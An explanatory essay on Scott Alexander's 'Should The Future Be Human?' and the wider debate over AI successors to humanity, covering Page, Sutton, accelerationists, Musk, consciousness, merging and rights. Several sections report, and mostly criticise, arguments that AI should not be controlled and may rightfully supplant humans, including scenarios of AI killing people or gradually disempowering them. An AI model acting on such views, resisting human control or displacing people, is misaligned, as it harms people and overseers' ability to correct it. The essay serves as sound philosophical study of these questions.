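# Scott Alexander's "Should The Future Be Human?" and the debate over AI successors to humanity

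## What did Larry Page, Richard Sutton and the accelerationists say about AI replacing humanity?

*Should The Future Be Human?* is a short essay by the American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten under the pen name Scott Alexander. He published it on 22 January 2024 under the heading "Machine Alignment Monday". (Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and behavior match what its makers or humanity intend.) Alexander asks whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. He answers, roughly, that it depends on the AI, that the acceptable kinds won't arise by default, and that no AI should replace people by force.

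Alexander wrote the essay in response to two news stories, and he sorts the people in them into two camps. One includes Google cofounder Larry Page and the effective accelerationists (e/acc), a movement begun in 2022 that wants to develop AI as fast as possible and claims no special loyalty to biological humans. The other includes Elon Musk and the effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good, and many of whom worry about AI. Alexander first thought the two camps had irreconcilable basic values, but then noticed that he would side with Page on some imaginable futures and with Musk on others.

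In this debate, a successor is an AI or a society of AIs that replaces humanity as the main force shaping the future. Successionism, a word Alexander never uses, is the view that this replacement would be acceptable or good. Succession includes futures where people lose control but live comfortably on Earth while AIs run the galaxy, as well as futures with no people.

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970 to attack experiments on animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). It means giving a being's interests less weight only because of its species. Page reportedly accused Musk of speciesism against beings that did not exist yet.

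### The quarrel between Page and Musk

The best-sourced account of Page's argument with Musk is *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times report by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023). They say the argument took place in July 2015, when Page was still running Google, at a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday at a Napa Valley resort. For the wider story they spoke with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, including two people who were at the party. According to the report, Page described a digital utopia in which humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist".

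Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk places the argument at a different party, in 2013. In Isaacson's version, as relayed by Fox Business in *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, Musk warned that AI might replace humans entirely, Page asked why it would matter if machines became more intelligent than people, and Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page then called Musk a "specist" (spelled that way in this account), and Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human, and he liked humanity.

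What the quarrel can explain depends on when it happened. If it happened in 2013, it helps explain why Musk tried to stop Google from buying the AI company DeepMind. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) retells Isaacson's story in that order. If it happened in July 2015, it came after Google completed the purchase in 2014, but it could help explain why Musk cofounded OpenAI later in 2015.

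Alexander's essay opens with a scene that combines two accounts. He quotes Business Insider's *Larry Page accused Elon Musk of favoring human species* (2023), which describes the 2015 party, then mentions that Isaacson dated the fight to 2013, and then gives the "pro-human" retort that Musk made to Page "at the time". Alexander's ellipsis omits Isaacson's date, so his readers can't see the discrepancy. None of the essay's arguments depend on the date.

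Both dates may be right, since Musk and Page could have had the same argument at two birthday parties. In a podcast interview for Tablet magazine on 1 December 2026, which 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) published in Chinese as *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk said that he used to stay at Page's house once or twice a month and that they had talked about the future of AI dozens of times, maybe a hundred.

Musk has told the story many times, and the details vary. In April 2023 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI existed because he and Page used to be close friends and talked about AI safety late at night at Page's house, as Thier reports. Three years later he testified in a federal court in Oakland, where he was suing OpenAI for allegedly betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, he placed the exchange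 in 2015 and said, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist.'" In the Tablet interview, Page makes the insult at the Napa party, and Musk responds by asking him which team he is on.

Musk testified under oath, which makes his account somewhat more credible. But he was also suing for more than $150 billion, and his case is stronger if OpenAI was founded to protect humanity. Nor is he a careful witness in general. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls him an "unreliable narrator" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. The reason to believe more than the basic outline of his story is that party guests have given accounts of it too.

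We know Page's side mostly through other people. Fox Business, Thier and Roytburg all quote Musk on the quarrel, but none of them quotes Page. In November 2023 Musk said that the two had not spoken in years and that he would like to be friends again, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he'd 'like to be friends again'* (2023). The fairest account of Page's views is in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), which came out years before the news reports. Tegmark calls Page's position "digital utopianism", the view that digital life is the next, welcome stage of cosmic evolution and that things will probably turn out well if people leave digital minds free. In Tegmark's account, Page also accuses Musk of speciesism.

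So Page very probably said it, and probably meant it. It is unclear whether he would have welcomed any winner of the competition, even a machine with no inner life, or assumed that the winner would be conscious and admirable, since the word "specieist" fits both views.

### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton has explained his reasons at much greater length. He is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from reward by trial and error, and he won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Alexander's essay does not mention him, although Sutton had already given a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023. He stated his view most clearly in September 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton*.

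Sutton argues first that succession is inevitable, from four premises:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence; they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

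Patel accepted all four, which was generous.

Sutton's first point, the lack of consensus, makes it hard to hold AI back, but his argument requires it to be impossible. Governments that disagree about nearly everything have still managed to ban particular things. Almost every state has joined the Montreal Protocol on gases that destroy the ozone layer, and the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. The Soviet Union then cheated on the weapons treaty on an enormous scale, so the record is mixed.

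The second premise looks safe as a forecast of what researchers will be able to build, but Sutton also takes reassurance from it. He says that humans have always made new minds, namely children, without understanding how they work, whereas people will understand AIs because they design them. Current AI doesn't fit this description well. Earlier in the same interview, Sutton complains that large language models are so complex, and their training data so uncontrolled, that they are a bad way to do science. He thinks such models are a dead end, so he can say that he has other AIs in mind. But if people can reach superintelligence by training systems they don't understand, they may well do that first, and the premise would then no longer be reassuring.

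Premise three depends on premise one, since researchers might stop if governments could agree to make them. Premise three is also a prediction about the people hearing it, and a researcher convinced that somebody will build superintelligence regardless has one less reason to hold off.

As for the fourth, intelligence and power are only loosely linked among humans. Physicists built the atomic bomb, for example, but politicians decided where to drop it. Sutton could reply that the gap between a physicist and a politician is tiny compared with the gap between a human and a superintelligence, so humans and chimpanzees make a better comparison. That's a good reply, but it assumes an AI that gathers power for its own purposes, and alignment researchers are trying to influence whether AIs will have such purposes.

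Even if all four premises hold, Sutton's conclusion is that succession to digital intelligence "or augmented humans" is inevitable, and a world run by people with improved brains would satisfy that. The premises also don't show that the result would be good. Sutton agrees that some of the possible outcomes are bad, and he wants to get to the question of how people should feel about where things are heading.

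Sutton suggests that people should feel proud, because the AIs are humanity's offspring. He tells a history of the universe in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things that can themselves design. He thinks people can choose to see those things as their children and celebrate their achievements, or to say "they're not us" and be horrified, though he admits it is odd that something people feel so strongly could be a choice.

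Patel answered that Nazis were humans too, and that if we learned the next generation would be Nazis, kinship wouldn't make us comfortable about handing them power. This seems right, and Sutton didn't really address it. He said that most people have little influence over who holds power anyway. His wording also suggests that calling AIs our offspring is a choice. If so, it can't also be a reason to welcome them, because someone who chooses not to call them that has made no mistake.

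Sutton's third claim is that humans should not try to control how this transition goes. In lectures he attributes calls to control AI to fear. With Patel he talked more about entitlement, saying that humans should avoid feeling that things should always go their way because they were here first. He considers it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future develop as one would like, since other people want other futures and the result is conflict. He thinks it is better to work on one's own goals and family. He is also open to change because he thinks the world is "pretty bad" now.

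Patel said that a Russian in the 1900s who was sick of the tsar should still have asked what kind of change the Bolshevik Revolution would bring. He also took up the comparison between AI and children. He said sensible parents don't plan their son's presidency, but they do try to teach him to be honest and to refuse to do harm, and people could try to do the same with AI. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel said he didn't think so, but that parents manage to raise their children without them.

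Another objection, which Patel did not make, seems even stronger. If imposing one's preferred future on everybody is aggressive, then building a superintelligence is about the most aggressive thing a person could do, because it determines far more of other people's future than asking for a delay does.

Near the end, Sutton says that if change comes, "we want it to be voluntary rather than imposed on people". He calls this a very important point, though his critics tend to skip it. It is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. He holds that succession is inevitable because power flows to the most intelligent whatever anyone wants, and it makes little sense to ask people to volunteer for that. And if nobody can speak for humanity to stop AI, as his first premise says, then nobody can consent to it on humanity's behalf either. Perhaps Sutton means only that each person should be free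 to join in or stay out. That freedom would have some value, but a person who stayed out would still have to live in a world that the AIs run.

### Effective accelerationism

Alexander's source on the accelerationists is another Business Insider article, which quotes one of the movement's websites. The site's writers call "technocapitalistic progress" inevitable. They say they have faith in "the adaptation process" where others have fear, and they want to speed it up until it reaches a "technocapital singularity", a point past which machines and markets transform everything. The line that caught Alexander's attention was "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure."

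Read literally, that is indifference. The writers are saying they don't much mind what kind of mind makes the progress, though they aren't asking for anyone to die. The movement's founder, Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, sounds less detached. He also disclaims any allegiance to biology, but his stated reason is that consciousness will have to move to other materials to reach the stars, so he at least wants consciousness to survive.

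Faith in adaptation is a weaker argument than any of Sutton's. Competition preserves whatever competes well, which includes valuable things like eyes and arguably market economies, but also parasites like tapeworms. An accelerationist who cares about consciousness needs a reason to think it helps machines compete, and faith in adaptation doesn't provide one.

### Musk and the "biological bootloader"

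That leaves Musk as humanity's defender, but his own posts make him a less convincing one. In August 2014 he posted, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was unfortunately looking more and more probable. A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's main system at startup and then has nothing left to do. In April 2025 he posted that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence", this time without expressing hope that it was wrong or calling it unfortunate. Arena's *The Silicon Man*, which records both posts, includes a cheerful successionist reading of them, in which immigrants at Ellis Island were bootloaders for their children too, and making superintelligence might be humanity's purpose.

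By October 2026 Musk himself had moved partway toward Page's view. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he had reinterpreted his old warning about humanity being a bootloader. He now said this could mean success for humanity, with superintelligence spreading beyond Earth. Page could have agreed with most of this in 2015, though Musk still worried about safety.

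Two months later, in the Tablet interview, Musk sounded more as he had at the party. Asked whether the bootloader idea was a tragedy or a law of nature, he said, in Huxiu's translation, that machine intelligence will exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but that humans should not leave the stage because of it. He argued that nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are, while humans have shown that they can cope with conditions on Earth, so humans should stay on as a safety net. 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类* (2026), stresses that this was an engineer's reason, not a sentimental one. It would no longer apply once digital minds proved reliable, which is a problem for anyone who wants Musk as a champion of humanity.

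He also said he would most like the future in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where people lead long and happy lives under the care of superintelligent machines that make nearly all the important decisions. Anyone who counts loss of control as succession, even when nobody dies, would have to count this future too.

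## Which AI successors does the essay judge good, and which bad?

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander tells two stories about the far future to explain why he could side with either Page or Musk.

In the optimistic story, AIs turn out a lot like people, only smarter, like Isaac Asimov's robots or R2-D2 from *Star Wars*. Their hopes and dreams differ from ours but are still recognizable as such. AIs and humans live together peacefully for a while, and some merge into cyborgs. The AIs and cyborgs then set off to settle the galaxy, while most humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because sexbots were more fun than real relationships. The new civilization remembers humanity fondly. It still has art, though that art would baffle us as *Ulysses* would baffle a caveman. It also has scientific and philosophical questions, squabbling political factions, and monuments to the great robots of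 the past.

The pessimistic story is about a paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that pursues one trivial goal. It kills all humans and converts the rest of the galaxy into paperclips. Neither it nor any of its parts is conscious. It makes no art, and it does science only to improve its paperclip technology. It hardly has factories, since it is mostly an expanding cloud of microscopic robots. It destroys the records of human history to use their atoms.

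Alexander expects the default outcome to fall between the two stories, and he could call it catastrophic or basically fine depending on in what ways it resembles each.

Alexander links to his 2016 post *Ascended Economy?* for a less extreme version of the bad ending. It starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the human race, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a suburban mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because each replacement raises profits. An algorithm-run fund buys the company, and its batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If every company automates like this, the economy can build mines, railways and even spaceships without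 anybody wanting them.

Alexander himself raised objections to this scenario. He argued that companies exist because a person somewhere down the chain is paying, so a closed loop, such as a mining-robot maker and a steel company that trade only with each other, should form only by accident. He also said he didn't expect this future, since a superintelligence would probably emerge suddenly from some lab before anyone had time to build an economy around it. The scenario is still useful to consider because nobody in it sets out to do anything terrible.

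Nearly everyone will prefer conscious, artistic, sociable AIs that leave people alone to an unconscious one that murders everybody, but Alexander's two main stories differ in too many ways for us to know which difference explains the preference. Mixed cases would help more, such as a single conscious mind that loves music or a bustling society of machines that feel nothing. Alexander doesn't offer any, but he does discuss three of the differences separately.

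### Consciousness

Alexander thinks it would be a loss, "maybe a total loss", if consciousness vanished from the universe forever, though he admits that this worry sounds mystical. If we're lucky, consciousness comes with information processing in general, and any AI clever enough to beat humanity will have at least as much of it as people do. If we're unlucky, it comes with only a few of the many useful ways to process information, and the AIs that beat us may not use those.

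Alexander's example of the unlucky case is Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight* (2006), in which a spaceship's crew meets aliens that are far more intelligent than humans but aren't conscious. The title refers to a real condition in which some people with damage to the visual cortex say they can't see an object but can guess its location much better than chance. So the brain can make some use of visual information even when the person can report no experience of seeing. But blindsight patients cope much worse than people who see normally, and pointing at a spot of light is far simpler than running a civilization.

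Alexander also remarks that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, that existing AIs have nothing like them, and that AIs built by deep learning may not need them. How much this matters depends on one's view of consciousness. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues took 14 indicators of consciousness from five scientific theories and checked AI systems for them. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), they concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one with these indicators. Their working assumption was computational functionalism, which *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) explains as the view that consciousness depends on performing the right computations, whatever the system is made of. If that's true, brain waves matter only for the computing they do, and an AI could do the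 same computing in some other way.

Other researchers think consciousness comes from features of living organisms that aren't computations at all. If so, the missing brain waves might be one symptom of a much larger difference between AI and living organisms. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) notes that this view would rule out consciousness in all current AI systems. Some computational theories also use contradictory signs of consciousness, so the same system can pass one theory's test and fail another's. According to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), some philosophers argue that AI agents built on language models may already meet the conditions of global workspace theory, which says a mind is conscious of whatever information it broadcasts to all its specialized parts.

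So Alexander was right to worry, but the brain waves are weak evidence unless one already holds a biological view of consciousness. Later in the essay he imagines a best case in which the AIs are "provably conscious", but nobody currently knows what such a proof would look like, so people may have to decide about a successor without one.

Nor can consciousness be enough. A galaxy full of conscious minds in agony would be worse than a galaxy full of paperclips.

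### Individuation

Alexander would more readily accept successors that were clearly many distinct individuals. He thinks modern AI is on track for this, since there are millions of instances of GPT. But he isn't sure that a society of AIs would work best as separate individuals, and he suspects many GPTs acting together might resemble a hive mind more than a nation.

Counting instances doesn't settle the matter. All the copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, so they start with the same knowledge and habits. They differ only in their current tasks and any memories they keep. Identical twins also start with the same genes, but they lead separate lives for decades and come to want different things. A copy that runs for one conversation has no time to diverge like that. Copies that ran for years with separate memories might diverge, though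 a company that sells a model usually wants every copy to behave the same way.

Some readers argued in the comments that the speed of light would force AIs to become separate individuals, because an AI on Mars couldn't wait for orders from Earth and would have to act as an agent in its own right. But Alexander's pessimistic story already allows for this delay. His paperclip maximizer may have several centers because of it, all with the goal of making paperclips.

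The ascended economy has individuation, since it contains many separate companies with competing aims, but Alexander still calls it "utterly pointless". So individuation doesn't guarantee a good future, and he never quite says why a good future needs it. Perhaps it's because much of what people care about, like friendship or a good argument, takes at least two. Individuation may also be safer, since a lone mind has nobody else to notice its mistakes.

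### Art, science, philosophy and curiosity

Some of this would come with any goal. Even a paperclip maximizer will study physics, if only to build better paperclip machines, and it might need a little philosophy to decide what counts as a paperclip. It would be curious about anything that might turn out to be useful, but not about questions whose answers couldn't help it.

Alexander thinks art and music could be different because they may come mostly from signaling, the drive to show other people how skilled or attractive you are. An AI with no sense of being one individual among many might have nobody to impress. He thinks music in particular looks like a spandrel, a biologist's word for a trait that arose as a side effect of other traits. He adds that if developers ruthlessly optimize an AI for one goal, all of these things, including curiosity, might disappear.

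These are guesses about evolution, and researchers still dispute whether music arose for courtship, for bonding groups together, or by accident. Even if it was an accident, today's AIs might acquire the taste without repeating it, by imitation, because developers train them on human writing that includes centuries of discussion of songs and poems. It's harder to say whether a model that writes poems on request would ever write one for itself, and training it to be more useful at work gives it no reason to.

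### Does anything matter besides joy?

One utilitarian reader objected in the comments that art and individuation should be irrelevant. If the successors feel more joy than suffering, the reader argued, judging them worse because their joy doesn't come from anything we'd recognize as art would be like looking down on people who enjoy genre novels. For this reader, the only hard part was working out how much joy one complex mind feels compared to many simple ones.

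Many replies discussed wireheading, which means stimulating pleasure directly so that a mind feels wonderful whatever is happening around it. If only joy matters, the ideal galaxy might be full of machines that do nothing but feel happy. Several readers found this nearly as bleak as the paperclips. One said that joy is a measurement of the good, so wireheading the universe is like seeing a finger point at something and responding by making a quadrillion fingers. Another compared joy to seasoning rather than the meal, because during a depression without any positive emotions they had still wanted to read novels, learn trivia and make loved ones happy.

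The utilitarian reasonably answered that stimulating the brain's reward system isn't the same as causing joy, so wireheading as people usually picture it may not be joyful at all. The utilitarian also argued that even if joy evolved as a signal, that doesn't determine its worth. Another reader replied that custom-built minds could surely produce joy more efficiently than humans, so a powerful enough joy maximizer would eventually have reason to take the humans' resources. The utilitarian accepted this, provided there was very strong evidence that the machines felt the joy.

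Most people will see that as a reason to give up the theory. Still, there is a gap in the essay where the objection applies. Alexander says he would miss art and separate minds, but he doesn't argue that they are good in themselves. The story from the reader who had been depressed comes closest to such an argument, but it shows only that people want more than joy. A utilitarian can reply that people are sometimes wrong about what is good.

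### Will humans and AIs merge?

If humans merge with the machines, as in Page's utopia, humanity would be upgraded more than replaced. Alexander is more confident about whether this will happen than about any of the other questions, and his answer is "not by default".

Alexander begins by pointing out that humans have never merged with their swords, guns, cars or laptops. Lack of technology is only part of the reason, he says. Surgeons could implant a gun in somebody's arm, but it would be a terrible idea.

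Medical implants are the obvious counterexample to Alexander's point, but it still holds for most people. Pacemakers regulate hearts, and deep-brain stimulators calm the tremors of Parkinson's disease. A cochlear implant sends electrical signals into the auditory nerve, and over months the wearer's brain learns to hear speech in them, which sounds a fair bit like merging with a tool. But these devices restore something the body has lost and have to be inside the body to work, and neither is true of a healthy person's phone. Alexander's point does depend on a handheld AI working about as well as an implanted one. If implanted AI worked noticeably better, many healthy people might accept surgery, as they already do to improve their looks.

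Alexander also argues that a brain–computer interface, a device that passes signals between a brain and a machine, isn't a merger. It would be like having a calculator in your head, which isn't much better than having one in your hand. For a paralyzed person, though, it would be much better. Merging with an AI would require rewiring every section of your brain, until it was unclear in what sense it was still yours. Doing this slowly, with the person approving each small step, would make it less frightening but might not leave any more of the person at the end.

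Alexander then compares merging with AI to chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to Alexander, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs alone for about ten years after that, but now the human adds nothing. He expects mergers with AI to go the same way, with the combination soon becoming worse than AIs alone. By the time anyone can merge, he thinks, it will no longer help.

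The early years roughly fit. In 1998 Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a PC. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but with them he only drew 3–3, because the machines canceled his advantage in calculation. In a 2005 online tournament open to any mix of people and computers, human–machine teams dominated even the strongest computers. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers, who were very good at getting the programs to look deeply into the right positions.

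Players call these teams centaurs. Shoresh and Loewenstein's *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) says that centaurs consistently took first place in the eight big tournaments of this type held from 2005 to 2008. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan graded the moves with a later chess program and found a less clear advantage. The centaurs matched that program's choices far more often than the unaided computers did, but they did slightly worse when measured by the size of their errors.

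Ten years looks too short, though. In 2014, 17 years after Deep Blue's victory, 30 players entered an online tournament that let them play as centaurs or leave everything to an engine (a chess program). Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reported that after 18 of the 29 rounds the centaurs led the engines 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. The lead was modest: if the two sides had been equally strong, luck would still produce such a lopsided split of the decisive games about one time in ten, and the centaurs also had the white pieces more often. But the result doesn't suggest that humans had stopped mattering by 2007, and a human-led team won the event (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). In Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (2017), Kasparov still had "no doubt" that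 a human with several programs was better than the strongest program alone, though he was also promoting an optimistic book about AI.

The window seems to have closed around 2020, when engines based on neural networks took over. The best evidence is from correspondence chess, where games last months or years and the rules allow computers. The Washington Times (2016) reported that 87 percent of the games in the 28th world championship final were draws. The winner said that success depended on giving the computer more good ideas than your opponent did. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that he used to win by out-researching his opponents, but that the new engines have changed everything. He took the title with only two wins, one of them because of a clerical error. The next final, which ended in August 2025, had 126 draws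 and 10 wins. Tani (2025) explains in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that all 10 wins came about because one player had died.

So the window lasted more like 20 years or a little longer, and Alexander was right that it closed. But these finals only show that it hardly matters which human is playing. Because they match centaurs against other centaurs, they can't show whether a centaur is now worse than an engine alone.

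Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) give reasons to expect worse in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*. They distinguish between helping a human and outperforming the machine alone. They define the gain from teaming up as P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}, where P is performance, H is the human and A is the AI, so the gain is positive only if the team beats its better member. They cite a meta-analysis in which AI help improved people's results on average, but the teams did no better on average than the better of the two alone. They also argue that when the machine is much stronger, a human has few chances to improve its choices and many to make them worse.

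Shoresh and Loewenstein found something similar in simulations. They paired Maia, a program that imitates human players, with Leela, an engine that taught itself chess, and had a third program choose whenever the two disagreed. When the partners were about equally strong, the better one scored 40 percent alone against a common opponent, and the team scored 54 percent. When Leela was far stronger, the team gained nothing. But a chooser that used the opponent's actual program to predict its replies still benefited from Maia's moves, even in the most unequal teams, so the weaker player still had some useful moves that no realistic chooser could identify.

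Chess is also an imperfect test of merging, because the human in a centaur team remains separate from the machine and can overrule it. A real merger may leave no separate human to do that. Alexander could answer that the brain would still be the slow part, which seems likely. But that would matter only to people who merge to compete, and others might merge to understand what the AIs are doing or to avoid being left out. Alexander allows for a few of these, eccentric rich people in the very far future, who will end up "slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else." That fits awkwardly with his own optimistic story, in which the cyborgs set off to settle the galaxy alongside the AIs.

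## May a good successor replace humanity against its will?

Suppose a successor is provably conscious, is a society of individuals, and cares about art and philosophy. In the second part of his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander says that a "residual core of resistance" would still bother him, and he explains it with a story. Scientists detect a massive alien fleet heading for Earth, translate some of its messages, and learn that the aliens plan to kill all humans and take the planet's resources. The aliens have far better technology, but humans might still win with a trick from science fiction, such as the microbes in *War of the Worlds* or the computer virus in *Independence Day*. Alexander asks whether we should use it.

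Alexander bets that even Larry Page would side with the humans. From there his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Humans would be right to fight the fleet, even though the aliens are more advanced and presumably just as conscious and individual as we are.
2. Fighting back isn't prejudice. A Native American who didn't want English colonists to wipe out Native Americans wasn't being racist.
3. What makes the resistance right is that the aliens would violate basic rights to life, liberty and property, which outweigh their admirable qualities.
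4. An AI that replaced humanity by force would violate the same rights.
5. So humans may resist such an AI, however admirable it is.

Alexander covers the fourth step in one word, "likewise". He then says he would be "most willing" to accept an AI that didn't want to replace us by force. This doesn't commit him to accepting every peaceful replacement.

### Would humans be right to fight?

Almost everybody will accept the first step, but the aliens in it are both attackers and non-human, and either could be the reason for fighting them. We can separate these reasons by reversing the story, so that a human fleet sets off to exterminate a peaceful alien civilization. If rights are what matter, the aliens may fight back and decent humans should hope they win. Most people seem to agree, at least when watching films like *Avatar* (2009), where the audience cheers for the aliens against a human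 mining company. So Alexander has good grounds for saying that the attack justifies the resistance.

The utilitarian commenter who thought that only joy matters also distrusted the alien story. On this view, we have an urge to fight invaders because creatures that reliably fight back are invaded less often. Even if Ukraine had known it would lose, its resistance would have made later invasions less likely. But if an invasion has already begun and nothing like it will ever happen again, fighting can't deter anybody, and the urge is a poor guide to what's right. The commenter imagined a million people facing extermination, with a 10 percent chance of saving themselves by releasing a weapon that will kill 10 million. On average, releasing it saves 100,000 people and kills 10 million, so the commenter concluded that they shouldn't do it in a true one-off.

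Another reader replied that this was the old dispute between utilitarians and people who believe in rights, since an invaded people may defend itself whatever the total suffering. A second said that a person who always minimizes harm is easy to blackmail, because a villain can make them murder any number of people by threatening to murder one more. A third used functional decision theory, in which you choose as if you were setting the policy that others predict you'll follow. On this argument, if the aliens can predict that you'll give up once they arrive, they'll come, even if they only come once. The utilitarian answered that it may well be good to be the sort of creature that resists, but that this doesn't settle what to do once the fleet has left and can't be turned back.

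That's a fair answer to the third reply, but the objection has other problems. The weapon example doesn't say who the 10 million are, and it's natural to picture bystanders, whereas in Alexander's story the dead would be the invaders. Most people think you may kill several attackers to save your own life, but not several passers-by. Deterrence also still matters with AI, because humans are the ones deciding what to build, and a widely known refusal to accept replacement by force might influence them.

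### What does the comparison with colonists show?

The second step clears people who resist an attack, but Page's charge of speciesism was a bit different because the digital beings he was defending didn't exist yet, so they weren't attacking anybody. A Native American who turned away harmless travelers only because they were English might have been racist, unlike one who fought off a massacre. But Musk reportedly told Page that the machines would destroy humanity, so he at least thought he was talking about an attack.

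Alexander says he means basic rights, not "fuzzy 'human rights'". This helps him answer the charge of speciesism, because rights that don't depend on being human can protect anyone. But they would then presumably protect conscious AIs too, and he doesn't discuss what humans would have to give up as a result. If an AI has rights to liberty and property, a company can't own it, and people can't delete it just to stay in charge. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith addresses this in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024). He argues that if we already share the world with AIs that matter morally, denying them any say because they aren't human would be speciesism. Denying them a say because their values differ from ours is no better, since the same reasoning would exclude plenty of humans.

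Carlsmith also explains why someone in Alexander's position needs to appeal to rights. A powerful enough utilitarian, like the joy maximizer that worried one of Alexander's readers, would see a better use for the atoms in our bodies. Anyone who judges a successor only by how wonderful its civilization would be has little basis for defending the humans in its way.

### Rights or loyalty?

The English philosopher Bernard Williams used a similar story to defend loyalty to one's own species in *The Human Prejudice*, a chapter published in 2006, three years after his death. It even mentions *Independence Day* and *War of the Worlds*, but these are the obvious examples for anyone writing about alien invasions, and there is no evidence that Alexander drew on the chapter.

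Williams thought that nothing is important from the point of view of the universe, because the universe doesn't have one. Human beings are important to us, and he didn't think this needed further justification. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking about their mental abilities. He thought this differed from racism because "It's a human being" already works as a reason on its own, whereas racists who had to defend themselves made up reasons, such as false claims about intelligence.

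Williams wrote that if hostile aliens proposed to eat us, it would be "quite crazy to debate their rights at ...". He considered benevolent aliens who want to manage us a harder case. They have run peaceful societies for much longer than we have and have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate on principle, and others would resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams said the resisters would be appealing to an ethical idea that people already use all the time. He then supposed that wise and fair-minded aliens might conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. People who trust only universal principles might have to agree, and he thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

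Alexander can reject those last aliens without picking a side, because killing people violates their rights even when the killers mean well. The managers are a harder case for him. If they impose their reforms, they violate our liberty. But if they win people over one generation at a time, by offering better schools and jobs, they violate nobody's rights, and only loyalty gives us a reason to resist. Relying on loyalty is a problem in the reversed story, where it gives us some reason to cheer for the human fleet.

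Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist, replied to Williams that favoring humans is a prejudice like the others, since a racist could also treat race as a basic reason and offer no excuses. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes work and never claimed that the difference between them was enough to prove his case. This is a good defense of Williams, but it doesn't resolve the main worry. *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a philosopher's teaching notes, argues that if favoring humans is group loyalty, we still have to ask which group loyalties are acceptable. Reading to your own children is a fine way to show family loyalty, but giving your nephew a job he can't do is less acceptable. Grau claims only that being human can count morally, and he doesn't try to work out when or how much.

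### What if nobody uses force?

Carlsmith published his essay six days before Alexander's. In it he separates two fears that people often run together: that AIs will kill people and steal their things, and that AIs with values we find worthless will end up steering the future. To look at the second fear alone, he imagines a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they spend their own money filling their garages with paperclips. Because they are smarter and better organized than everyone else, they gradually and legally become the most powerful group on Earth. Other people keep large, safe backyards, but most of the universe's resources go into paperclips.

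Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. But distant galaxies don't belong to us, and the sect hasn't attacked anyone, so he thinks we may compete with it but not treat it as an invader. Alexander's rights lead to the same conclusion, since they protect the backyards but not the galaxies.

The backyards might not stay safe, though. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose nearly all their influence without any AI trying to seize power. Economies and governments treat people fairly well partly because they need them. Workers' pay has made up about 60 percent of US GDP for over a century. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AIs do all of this work instead, companies and governments lose much of their reason to look after people, and any company or country that holds back from replacing people for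 their sake loses out to competitors that don't.

In the milder version, people stay comfortable but lose their say. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which now have better tools and bigger audiences for their art but little power in the countries around them. In the worse version, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford to live.

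This comparison is awkward for Alexander, who used Native Americans as his example of people resisting force. Colonists killed a great many of them, but Native Americans also lost land under the Dawes Act of 1887, which divided tribal land into private plots. Their holdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934, and much of that loss happened through sales and paperwork.

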